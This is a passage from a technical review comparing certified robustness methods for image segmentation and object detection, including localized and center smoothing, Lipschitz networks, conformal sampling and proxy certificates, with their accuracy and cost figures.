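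The collective certificate guarantees how many pixels keep their labels, but not which ones. In the two-pixel example, an attack of 0.3 might change the left label or the right one. A pixel-by-pixel certificate is more useful for protecting a particular pedestrian, because the attacker can use the whole attack budget on the pedestrian's cell, where the noise is weakest. The collective certificate is better suited to scoring a whole image.

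### Gains that depend on local evidence

Localized smoothing works best for a network whose prediction for each pixel depends only on that pixel's cell, because noise elsewhere then doesn't reduce accuracy. The researchers built such a network by dividing each Pascal VOC photograph into four parts and having U-Net segment each part with the rest of the image blacked out. Localized smoothing had the same mean IoU as SegCertify, and its average certified radius was larger by up to 0.22 (reported as 22.4 percentage points).

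They then tested localized smoothing on an ordinary U-Net, which can use the whole image, with a 3 × 5 grid and 10,240 noisy copies for each cell. Some settings improved both accuracy and robustness over SegCertify. With noise settings of 0.09 and 0.2, localized smoothing reached a mean IoU of 52.4% and an average certified radius of 0.25, against 46.3% and 0.24 for SegCertify at σ = 0.1. It gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness wherever mean IoU was above 35.3%, so at least on this network, some of the accuracy lost to uniform noise was avoidable.

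Much of the gain in robustness comes from the collective calculation. With settings of 0.15 and 1.0, checking each pixel separately certified nothing beyond a radius of 0.45. That matches the sampling cap for noise at 0.15, because 10,240 unanimous votes can certify only about 2.97σ in an image of this size. The collective linear program raised the largest certified attack to 1.15, but only for some of the pixels.

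That comparison gave each pixel the same number of votes under both methods. But localized smoothing needs a separate set of noisy copies for each of the 15 cells, so it ran the network 15 times as often. When the researchers used all 153,600 copies for every pixel in SegCertify, SegCertify did better at most accuracy levels. Localized smoothing still did better only where mean IoU was between 52.4% and 57.8% or above 60.8%. The extra copies raise SegCertify's sampling cap from about 2.97σ to 3.72σ, which probably explains much of the change.

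Localized smoothing did worse on Cityscapes, where the researchers used DeepLabV3, half-size images and a 4 × 6 grid. With the same total number of copies, it beat SegCertify only for models with a mean IoU below 0.11. Using 24 times as many copies raised that limit only to 0.21, so a shortage of samples was not the main problem. The researchers suggest that DeepLabV3 may use more distant evidence than U-Net, or that grid distance may be a poor guide to what it uses. They had also trained these networks on uniform noise, whereas they had trained the U-Net on the localized pattern.

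These results suggest that localized smoothing conflicts with another way of coping with noise, in which a network uses context from the rest of the scene to compensate for a noisy patch. Localized smoothing puts its strongest noise on distant context, so networks that rely more on the whole image should gain less from the method.

Experiments on graphs provide better evidence that the idea itself works. In the Citeseer dataset, each node is a scientific paper linked to others by citations, and the task is to predict its topic. Here the noise randomly deletes a paper's attributes instead of adding Gaussian values. Against attacks that delete attributes, localized smoothing gave average certified radii up to three times as large as those from uniform noise. Its most accurate model was also about seven percentage points more accurate than the best model under uniform noise. The gains were smaller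 against attacks that add attributes. The network in this test gave most weight to closely connected papers, and the researchers matched the noise to that structure.

### The cost of separate noise patterns

The 1,204 seconds per image that Massena and colleagues report for localized smoothing come from the Cityscapes experiment, where the grid had 24 cells. They also report that the method needs about 15 times as many noisy copies as SegCertify, but that factor is the number of cells in the Pascal VOC grid. (Massena and colleagues also call the noise isotropic, meaning the same in every direction, but the method depends on its being uneven.)

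SegCertify also used 153,600 copies in the Cityscapes comparison, so the 1,204 seconds are mainly due to the sample size the researchers chose. The linear program added only 2.8 seconds. At the same speed per copy, 100 copies for each of the 24 cells would take about 19 seconds, compared with less than one second for SegCertify with 100 copies. The more generous Cityscapes test, with 153,600 copies for each cell, would take about eight hours per image. On the smaller Pascal VOC images, U-Net needed 70 seconds for 153,600 copies.

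Localized smoothing with a one-cell grid is the same as SegCertify, so it never has to do worse. But finding a better grid takes many experiments, and the U-Net results depended on training a new network for each noise pattern.

### Limiting the change in the whole output

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) limits how far an attack can move the whole output, under a distance the user chooses, rather than certifying individual pixels. For two regions, the distance could be one minus their IoU (the Jaccard distance). For two label maps, it could be the number of pixels on which they differ.

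The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs from noisy copies of the image. Suppose that, for every attack up to size ε, more than half of the attacked image's noisy outputs stay within distance r of the original centre. The attacked image's own smallest ball contains at least half of those outputs, and its radius is at most r. At least one output must therefore lie both in that ball and within r of the original centre, so the two centres are at most 2r apart. Finding the exact centre is difficult, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit to 3r.

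More noise has two opposing effects on r. An attack shifts the noise by ε/σ standard deviations, so a larger σ lowers the share of unattacked outputs that must lie within r. With the small safety margin used in the experiments, the required share is 98% at ε = 2σ and 87% at ε = σ. But more noise also spreads the outputs, which raises r. For a fixed attack size, Kumar and Goldstein got tighter limits with less noise, so the spread had the larger effect.

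Sampling error limits how far the noise can be reduced. Kumar and Goldstein add an allowance for it to the required share. In their face-detection experiment, which used 10,000 copies to compute the certificate, the allowance raises the required share at ε = 2σ from 98% to about 99.95%. With slightly less noise, the required share would exceed 100% and the procedure would fail.

The experiment certified the box that a detector draws around a face. At ε = 2σ, the certified Jaccard distance stayed below 0.2 for attacks of up to 0.5, so the box on an attacked image would overlap the original box by at least 80%. The distance is a median over 50 images, so the guarantee was weaker for some faces. A single box is also a much simpler output than a segmentation of a street scene into 19 classes.

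For segmentation, Kumar and Goldstein argue that center smoothing avoids the uncertain pixels that SegCertify leaves unlabelled, but they did not test this. The localized-smoothing study tested it on the U-Net that processed only one quarter of the image at a time. Center smoothing never abstained, but both SegCertify and localized smoothing gave better combinations of accuracy and certified radius.

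The factor of three probably explains some of its weakness. If the required share of noisy label maps differs from the central one on up to 8% of pixels, the certificate allows an attack to change up to 24%. It does not identify which pixels could change, so certified accuracy is calculated as if all of them had been correctly labeled. A map with 90% accuracy would have a certified accuracy of only 66%.

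### Medians for object detection

Most detectors draw many boxes, and a similar method can certify the position of each one. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) treats the four coordinates of a box as separate numbers and takes the median of each over the noisy copies. Under an attack of size ε, each median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the unattacked results. These are the 16th and 84th percentiles at ε = σ, and about the 2nd and 98th at ε = 2σ.

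They use the median because a few extreme results can shift an average a lot. A guarantee for the average therefore depends on the whole range of possible outputs, which may be unlimited, while the guarantee for the median depends only on how closely the results cluster around it.

If the position of an edge of the box is normally distributed under noise, with a standard deviation of s pixels, an attack can move its median by at most sε/σ pixels. If doubling σ also doubles s, this limit stays the same, just as a classifier with a flat boundary has the same certified radius at every noise level. If the extra noise makes the detector confuse one object with another, s can grow faster than σ, which weakens the guarantee.

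The detector can also miss an object in some noisy copies, and the method gives a missing box infinite coordinates. If the detector finds a car in 80% of the copies, the upper percentile becomes infinite once Φ(ε/σ) exceeds 0.8, so the certificate for the car ends at σΦ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84σ. A classifier would get the same radius from an 80% vote.

A detector produces boxes in no fixed order, so one extra detection could pair the coordinates of a car with those of a dog. Chiang and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping boxes by class or location and then sorting each group. They also put a denoiser before the detector to make its results more consistent and to avoid retraining existing detectors. A box counts as certifiably correct only if its class cannot change and it still overlaps the true box enough in its worst permitted position. Checking the overlap requires testing 16 combinations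 of extreme coordinates. On photographs from the COCO dataset, they obtained the first certified detector with nontrivial accuracy.

### Certifying explanations pixel by pixel

An attribution map highlights the pixels that most influenced a classifier's decision. Small perturbations to the image can alter the map drastically without changing the decision. To address this, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* simplifies the map to one importance label per pixel, which turns the task into segmentation. The procedure treats the attribution method as a black box, and the paper tests it with 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers.

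As in SegCertify, more noise gives a larger radius but makes the highlighted area more likely to vary between noisy copies, which causes abstentions. A stable map can still be a poor explanation, so the study also measures whether the certified pixels fall on the right object and whether they affect the classifier's decision. These checks matter more as σ rises, because the votes come from explanations of how the classifier behaves on noisy images, and it may rely on different features on clean ones.

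## Comparisons with other kinds of robustness guarantee

Every method discussed so far gets its guarantee from noise, so the losses could come from the noise itself or from the difficulty of certifying a segmentation by any means. Networks that can be certified without noise help distinguish these two causes. They also give up accuracy for robustness, so that trade-off is not unique to smoothing. But they never abstain, and they do not need heavier noise to make up for having too few samples.

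No method can guarantee the correct label for a pixel up to radius r in both of two images that lie less than 2r apart and have different true labels at that pixel. Some third image lies within r of both, and the model can give the pixel only one label there. At r = 0.17 this conflict should be rare. A change of 0.2 in all three colours of a single pixel has an ℓ2 norm of 0.35, slightly more than 2r, so only very small or faint details are affected. Most of the accuracy that networks lose at this radius is probably recoverable in principle.

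The most obvious way to avoid noise is formal verification, which encodes the network as a set of constraints and passes them to a solver. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that finding an exact answer is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so the solving time can increase sharply as the networks grow. A Cityscapes HRNet has about 66 million parameters, but according to Massena and colleagues, the segmentation networks in even the leading verification competitions have fewer than a million.

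### Networks with a limited rate of change

Massena and colleagues build the guarantee into the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if changing its input by a distance ‖δ‖ changes its output by at most L‖δ‖. The constants L of successive layers multiply, so a network whose layers all have a constant of 1 also has a constant of at most 1. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input, and training keeps this factor at 1. Standard attention layers have no finite constant, which rules out ordinary transformers, so the researchers used the convolutional network DeepLabV3.

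The network gives each pixel a score for every class. The gap between the two highest scores is the pixel's margin, and its label is safe up to

R = margin/(L√2).

The √2 appears because the smallest change in the scores that closes the gap lowers the leading score by half the gap and raises the runner-up by the other half. With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 for "road" and 1.6 for "pavement", the margin is 0.4 and the radius is 0.4/√2 ≈ 0.28.

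Randomized smoothing is a version of the same idea. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p) in a smoothed model is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, whatever the base model. Dividing the smoothed margin by its Lipschitz constant gives the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues. More noise lowers the constant, but it also shrinks the margin by making the votes less decisive. A Lipschitz network has a fixed constant, so its certified radius depends on whether training can produce wide margins.

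Wide margins also reduce accuracy. When Massena and colleagues trained a Lipschitz DeepLabV3 for accuracy alone, it labelled 92.1% of Cityscapes pixels correctly, with a mean IoU of 0.52. The same architecture without the constraint reached 94.4% and 0.65. The Lipschitz network's margins were still too small to certify anything useful. To get meaningful radii, the researchers had to change the temperature, a setting in the training loss that trades accuracy for margin. It plays much the same role as σ in smoothing, but is chosen during training.

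### One attack budget for the whole image

The Lipschitz constant limits the change in the entire output, meaning the scores of all pixels together, so the more an attacker changes one pixel's scores, the less they can change the others. To flip a set of pixels, the attacker needs a perturbation whose squared norm is at least the sum of the pixels' squared radii.

This makes the worst case easy to compute. The calculation sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, counting any pixel that is already wrong as having a radius of zero. It then adds up the squared radii until the next one would push the total above ε², where ε is the size of the attack. No attack of that size can leave more pixels wrong than the number added so far, so the remaining share is the guaranteed accuracy.

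Suppose every pixel in a million-pixel image is correct and has a radius of 0.01. An attack of size 0.17 could flip any one of them, so none has an individual guarantee at that size. But the attack could flip at most 289 together, because 0.17² is 289 times 0.01², so the guaranteed accuracy is 99.97%.

Unlike SegCertify's guaranteed accuracy, a Lipschitz network's is therefore not a count of separately certified pixels. The difference is large in practice. On 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 81.8% at ε = 0.1 to 77.3% at ε = 0.17. This is a loss of about 47,000 pixels for an increase of 0.019 in ε², which implies that those pixels had radii of roughly 0.0006 each.

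At that radius, an object covering 10,000 pixels could vanish under an attack of size 0.06 if the attacker concentrated the whole attack on it. This probably explains why the guaranteed IoU for the class "person" fell from 0.47 without an attack to 0.32 at ε = 0.01, 0.11 at 0.05 and 0.04 at 0.1. An ℓ2 norm of 0.01 amounts to changing a single colour value by only two and a half steps.

The same weakness appears on colonoscopy images, in which the network looks for polyps. At ε = 0.1 the certificate guarantees only that an attack can hide no more than 61% of the polyp pixels on average, and at ε = 0.3 no more than 87%. Real attacks may well do less damage, since the calculation assumes that the attacker can produce any output change of the permitted size, including many that no actual image would produce. When Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet photographs with three methods, accuracy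 stayed above the guaranteed level by a margin that grew with ε.

### The comparison with SegCertify

For the comparison on Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues applied SegCertify to the unconstrained, noise-trained DeepLabV3 described earlier. They tested SegCertify on only 100 images because it is slow, but tested their own method on the whole test set.

| Radius | Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
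|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The 38.9% figure is weak evidence about smoothing in general, because 60 noisy copies are too few to certify this radius at σ = 0.2. Doubling the copies added only three seconds, so there is no good reason to stop at 60. With 120 copies, SegCertify beats the Lipschitz network by 7.5 points, and its guarantee also specifies which pixels are safe.

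The Lipschitz network's advantage is that it is about 600 times faster, and a certificate in a tenth of a second is fast enough for some real-time uses. But much of that gap seems to come from SegCertify's software. If 60 extra copies take three seconds, running the network 120 times takes about six of SegCertify's 63 seconds. Most of the rest is probably spent computing a p-value for each of a million pixels. A p-value depends only on the number of votes, and 120 copies allow only 121 different counts, so a small lookup table could replace the million calculations. The Lipschitz network might then be closer to 60 times faster.

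SegCertify's higher accuracy could come from a tighter certificate or from a better base model, since its network did not have to satisfy the Lipschitz constraint. To find out which, the researchers applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 photographs of pets and a radius of 0.1. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more than the Lipschitz bound did, and took about 2,000 times as long. On Cityscapes, SegCertify led with only 120 copies, so its better base model probably accounts for that lead. The test may slightly understate how well smoothing can perform, because the researchers do not mention training this network on noise.

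Classifiers show a similar pattern. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists certified accuracies on ImageNet at radius 0.14. Smoothing a ResNet-50 with 2,000 copies gives 56.1%, while the best Lipschitz network listed, which has two billion parameters, reaches 41.2%. Massena and colleagues accept that their networks struggle to match smoothing when it can use many samples or a diffusion model. They suggest tightening the bound by considering which output changes an attacker can cause.

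A Lipschitz certificate involves no sampling, so in theory it has no failure probability, but the software that computes it can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in a widely used certifier for classifiers. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.4% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more of them than would be possible if the certificates were correct. A common method for calculating a layer's Lipschitz constant also approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and therefore a radius that is too large.

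Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the segmentation network, have since extended the approach to object detection. *LipSSD* applies Lipschitz constraints to a detector that finds all its boxes in a single pass.

### Testing random perturbations instead of all of them

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, leave fewer than one Cityscapes pixel in a thousand uncertified. Their method samples perturbed images and uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that predicts the range of future results from past ones. For a given image and radius, the simplest version works as follows:

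1. Draw random perturbations uniformly from the ℓ2 ball of that radius and run the ordinary network on the perturbed images. Record the average and the spread of every score in the output.
2. Draw 921 more, and for each one note the largest deviation of any score from its average, measured in units of that score's spread.
3. Take the second-largest of those 921 deviations as a limit, which gives a permitted range for every score.
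4. Certify a pixel if its predicted class keeps the highest score even when that score is at the bottom of its range and all the others are at the top of theirs.

Step 2 takes a maximum over the whole output, so one test covers all the pixels and the method needs no correction for multiple testing. The researchers state 99% coverage with 0.997 confidence. The confidence is actually slightly higher, about 0.999, because if 1% of all perturbations exceeded some limit, the chance that at most one of 921 draws would exceed it is about 0.001.

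The comparison covers 200 images. These are the shares of pixels without a certificate:

| Radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

(The original table credits the SegCertify column to Fiacchini and Alamo, whose cited paper is about linear control systems. The figures match SegCertify's published abstention rates, and the accompanying text credits the method to Fischer and colleagues, so only the citation is wrong.)

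SegCertify guarantees, with probability at least 0.999 over its sampling, that *no* perturbation in the ball changes the smoothed model's class at any certified pixel. By contrast, Hashemi and colleagues guarantee, with confidence 0.997, that at least 99% of *randomly drawn* perturbations leave the ordinary network's labels unchanged at all the certified pixels. Up to 1% of perturbations could still change some of those labels, and an attacker can search for them.

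In high dimension, random perturbations are a very weak test of robustness. A random perturbation of norm 0.17 is spread over all 6.3 million values of a full Cityscapes frame, so it changes each value by about 0.00007 and moves the image about as little in any particular direction. Suppose a pixel's decision boundary is flat and 0.001 away. A random draw would have to land some 15 standard deviations from the average to cross it, which will never happen in practice, but an attacker could cross it with less than a hundredth of the permitted norm.

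This also explains why the uncertified share hardly rises when the radius grows fivefold. The method in effect tests the network under noise of level 0.00007, while SegCertify uses 0.25 for the same radius, more than 3,000 times as much. SegCertify needs the heavier noise because its guarantee covers the worst direction as well as the typical one. Smoothing with the weaker noise and 921 copies would certify only a radius below 0.0002 against every perturbation.

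Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees differ, and suggest that a more robust form of conformal inference could extend theirs to the worst case without giving up much. This seems optimistic, because such methods allow for perturbations whose distribution differs somewhat from the sampled one. If an attacker always uses one chosen perturbation, the two distributions barely overlap.

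Still, the method has advantages. It certifies the deployed network rather than a smoothed version of it, and 99% coverage may be enough for sensor noise. It is also more informative when the perturbation has only a few degrees of freedom, such as the darkening of a handful of bright pixels, because random draws can then explore most of the possibilities. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, an earlier paper, trained a small substitute network to narrow the predicted ranges, but could handle changes to only a few pixels. The newer work replaces that network with a calculation on sampled outputs, which lets it test changes to the entire image. On Cityscapes this refinement made little difference, so the researchers used the simple version above, which took 210 seconds per image.

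### Accepting some false approvals

Zargarbashi and colleagues still require the guarantee to cover every perturbation of an input, but not to hold for every input. Their proxy certificate avoids most of the sampling for a classifier by adding noise to the image once, running the network and approving the label if its score is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on each of 200 to 500 unlabelled images, then choose the lowest threshold at which the faster rule seldom approves an image that smoothing could not certify. An attack can make approval more likely, but the smoothing theorem limits by how much. For a final error rate of 5% at σ = 0.5, the error rate on clean images must stay below 2.7% at radius 0.14 and below 0.4% at radius 0.5. With 500 images, the second limit allows only one mistaken approval. At radius 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, and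 500 images are too few to show that the rate is below it.

The proxy therefore saves computation mostly at small radii. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, it approved 56% of images, while full smoothing certified 70%. At radius 0.5, the figures were 29% and 55%. Approval takes one run of the network instead of 1,950, but choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51. Sending the rejected images to the full certificate recovers all of the lost coverage at radius 0.14, but the total then falls only to 829 runs.

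In exchange, the user accepts that up to 5% of all inputs may be approved with a label that an attack has changed. If the system approves 56% of inputs, as many as 9% of its approvals could therefore be false. The estimated error in this test was lower, at 2.3% of inputs. The limit is also an average, so the error rate for a rare class can exceed it, and it gives no assurance about any particular image.

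The experiments cover image and text classification. For segmentation, the most natural equivalent would be to limit the average share of falsely approved pixels. A limit of 5% would allow about 105,000 of them in every Cityscapes frame, possibly all in one place. That is looser than any error budget Fischer and colleagues tried.

### The guarantees side by side

The compute figures below come from different hardware and image sizes, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The proxy certificate's figures are for whole-image labels.

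| Method | What stays the same | Perturbations covered | Probability | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | The smoothed model's class at every certified pixel | All in the ℓ2 ball | At least 0.999 for each image | 60–120 runs, about 60 s |
| Lipschitz network | At least a stated share of correct labels, without saying which | All in the ℓ2 ball | Certain, if the software computes the constant correctly | 1 run, about 0.1 s |
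| Random perturbations | The ordinary network's class at every certified pixel | At least 99% of uniform random draws from the ball | Confidence of 0.997 | At least 921 runs, 210 s |
| Proxy certificate | The smoothed classifier's label for an approved image | All in the ℓ2 ball | False approvals on at most 5% of inputs, on average | 51 runs, after a one-off calibration |
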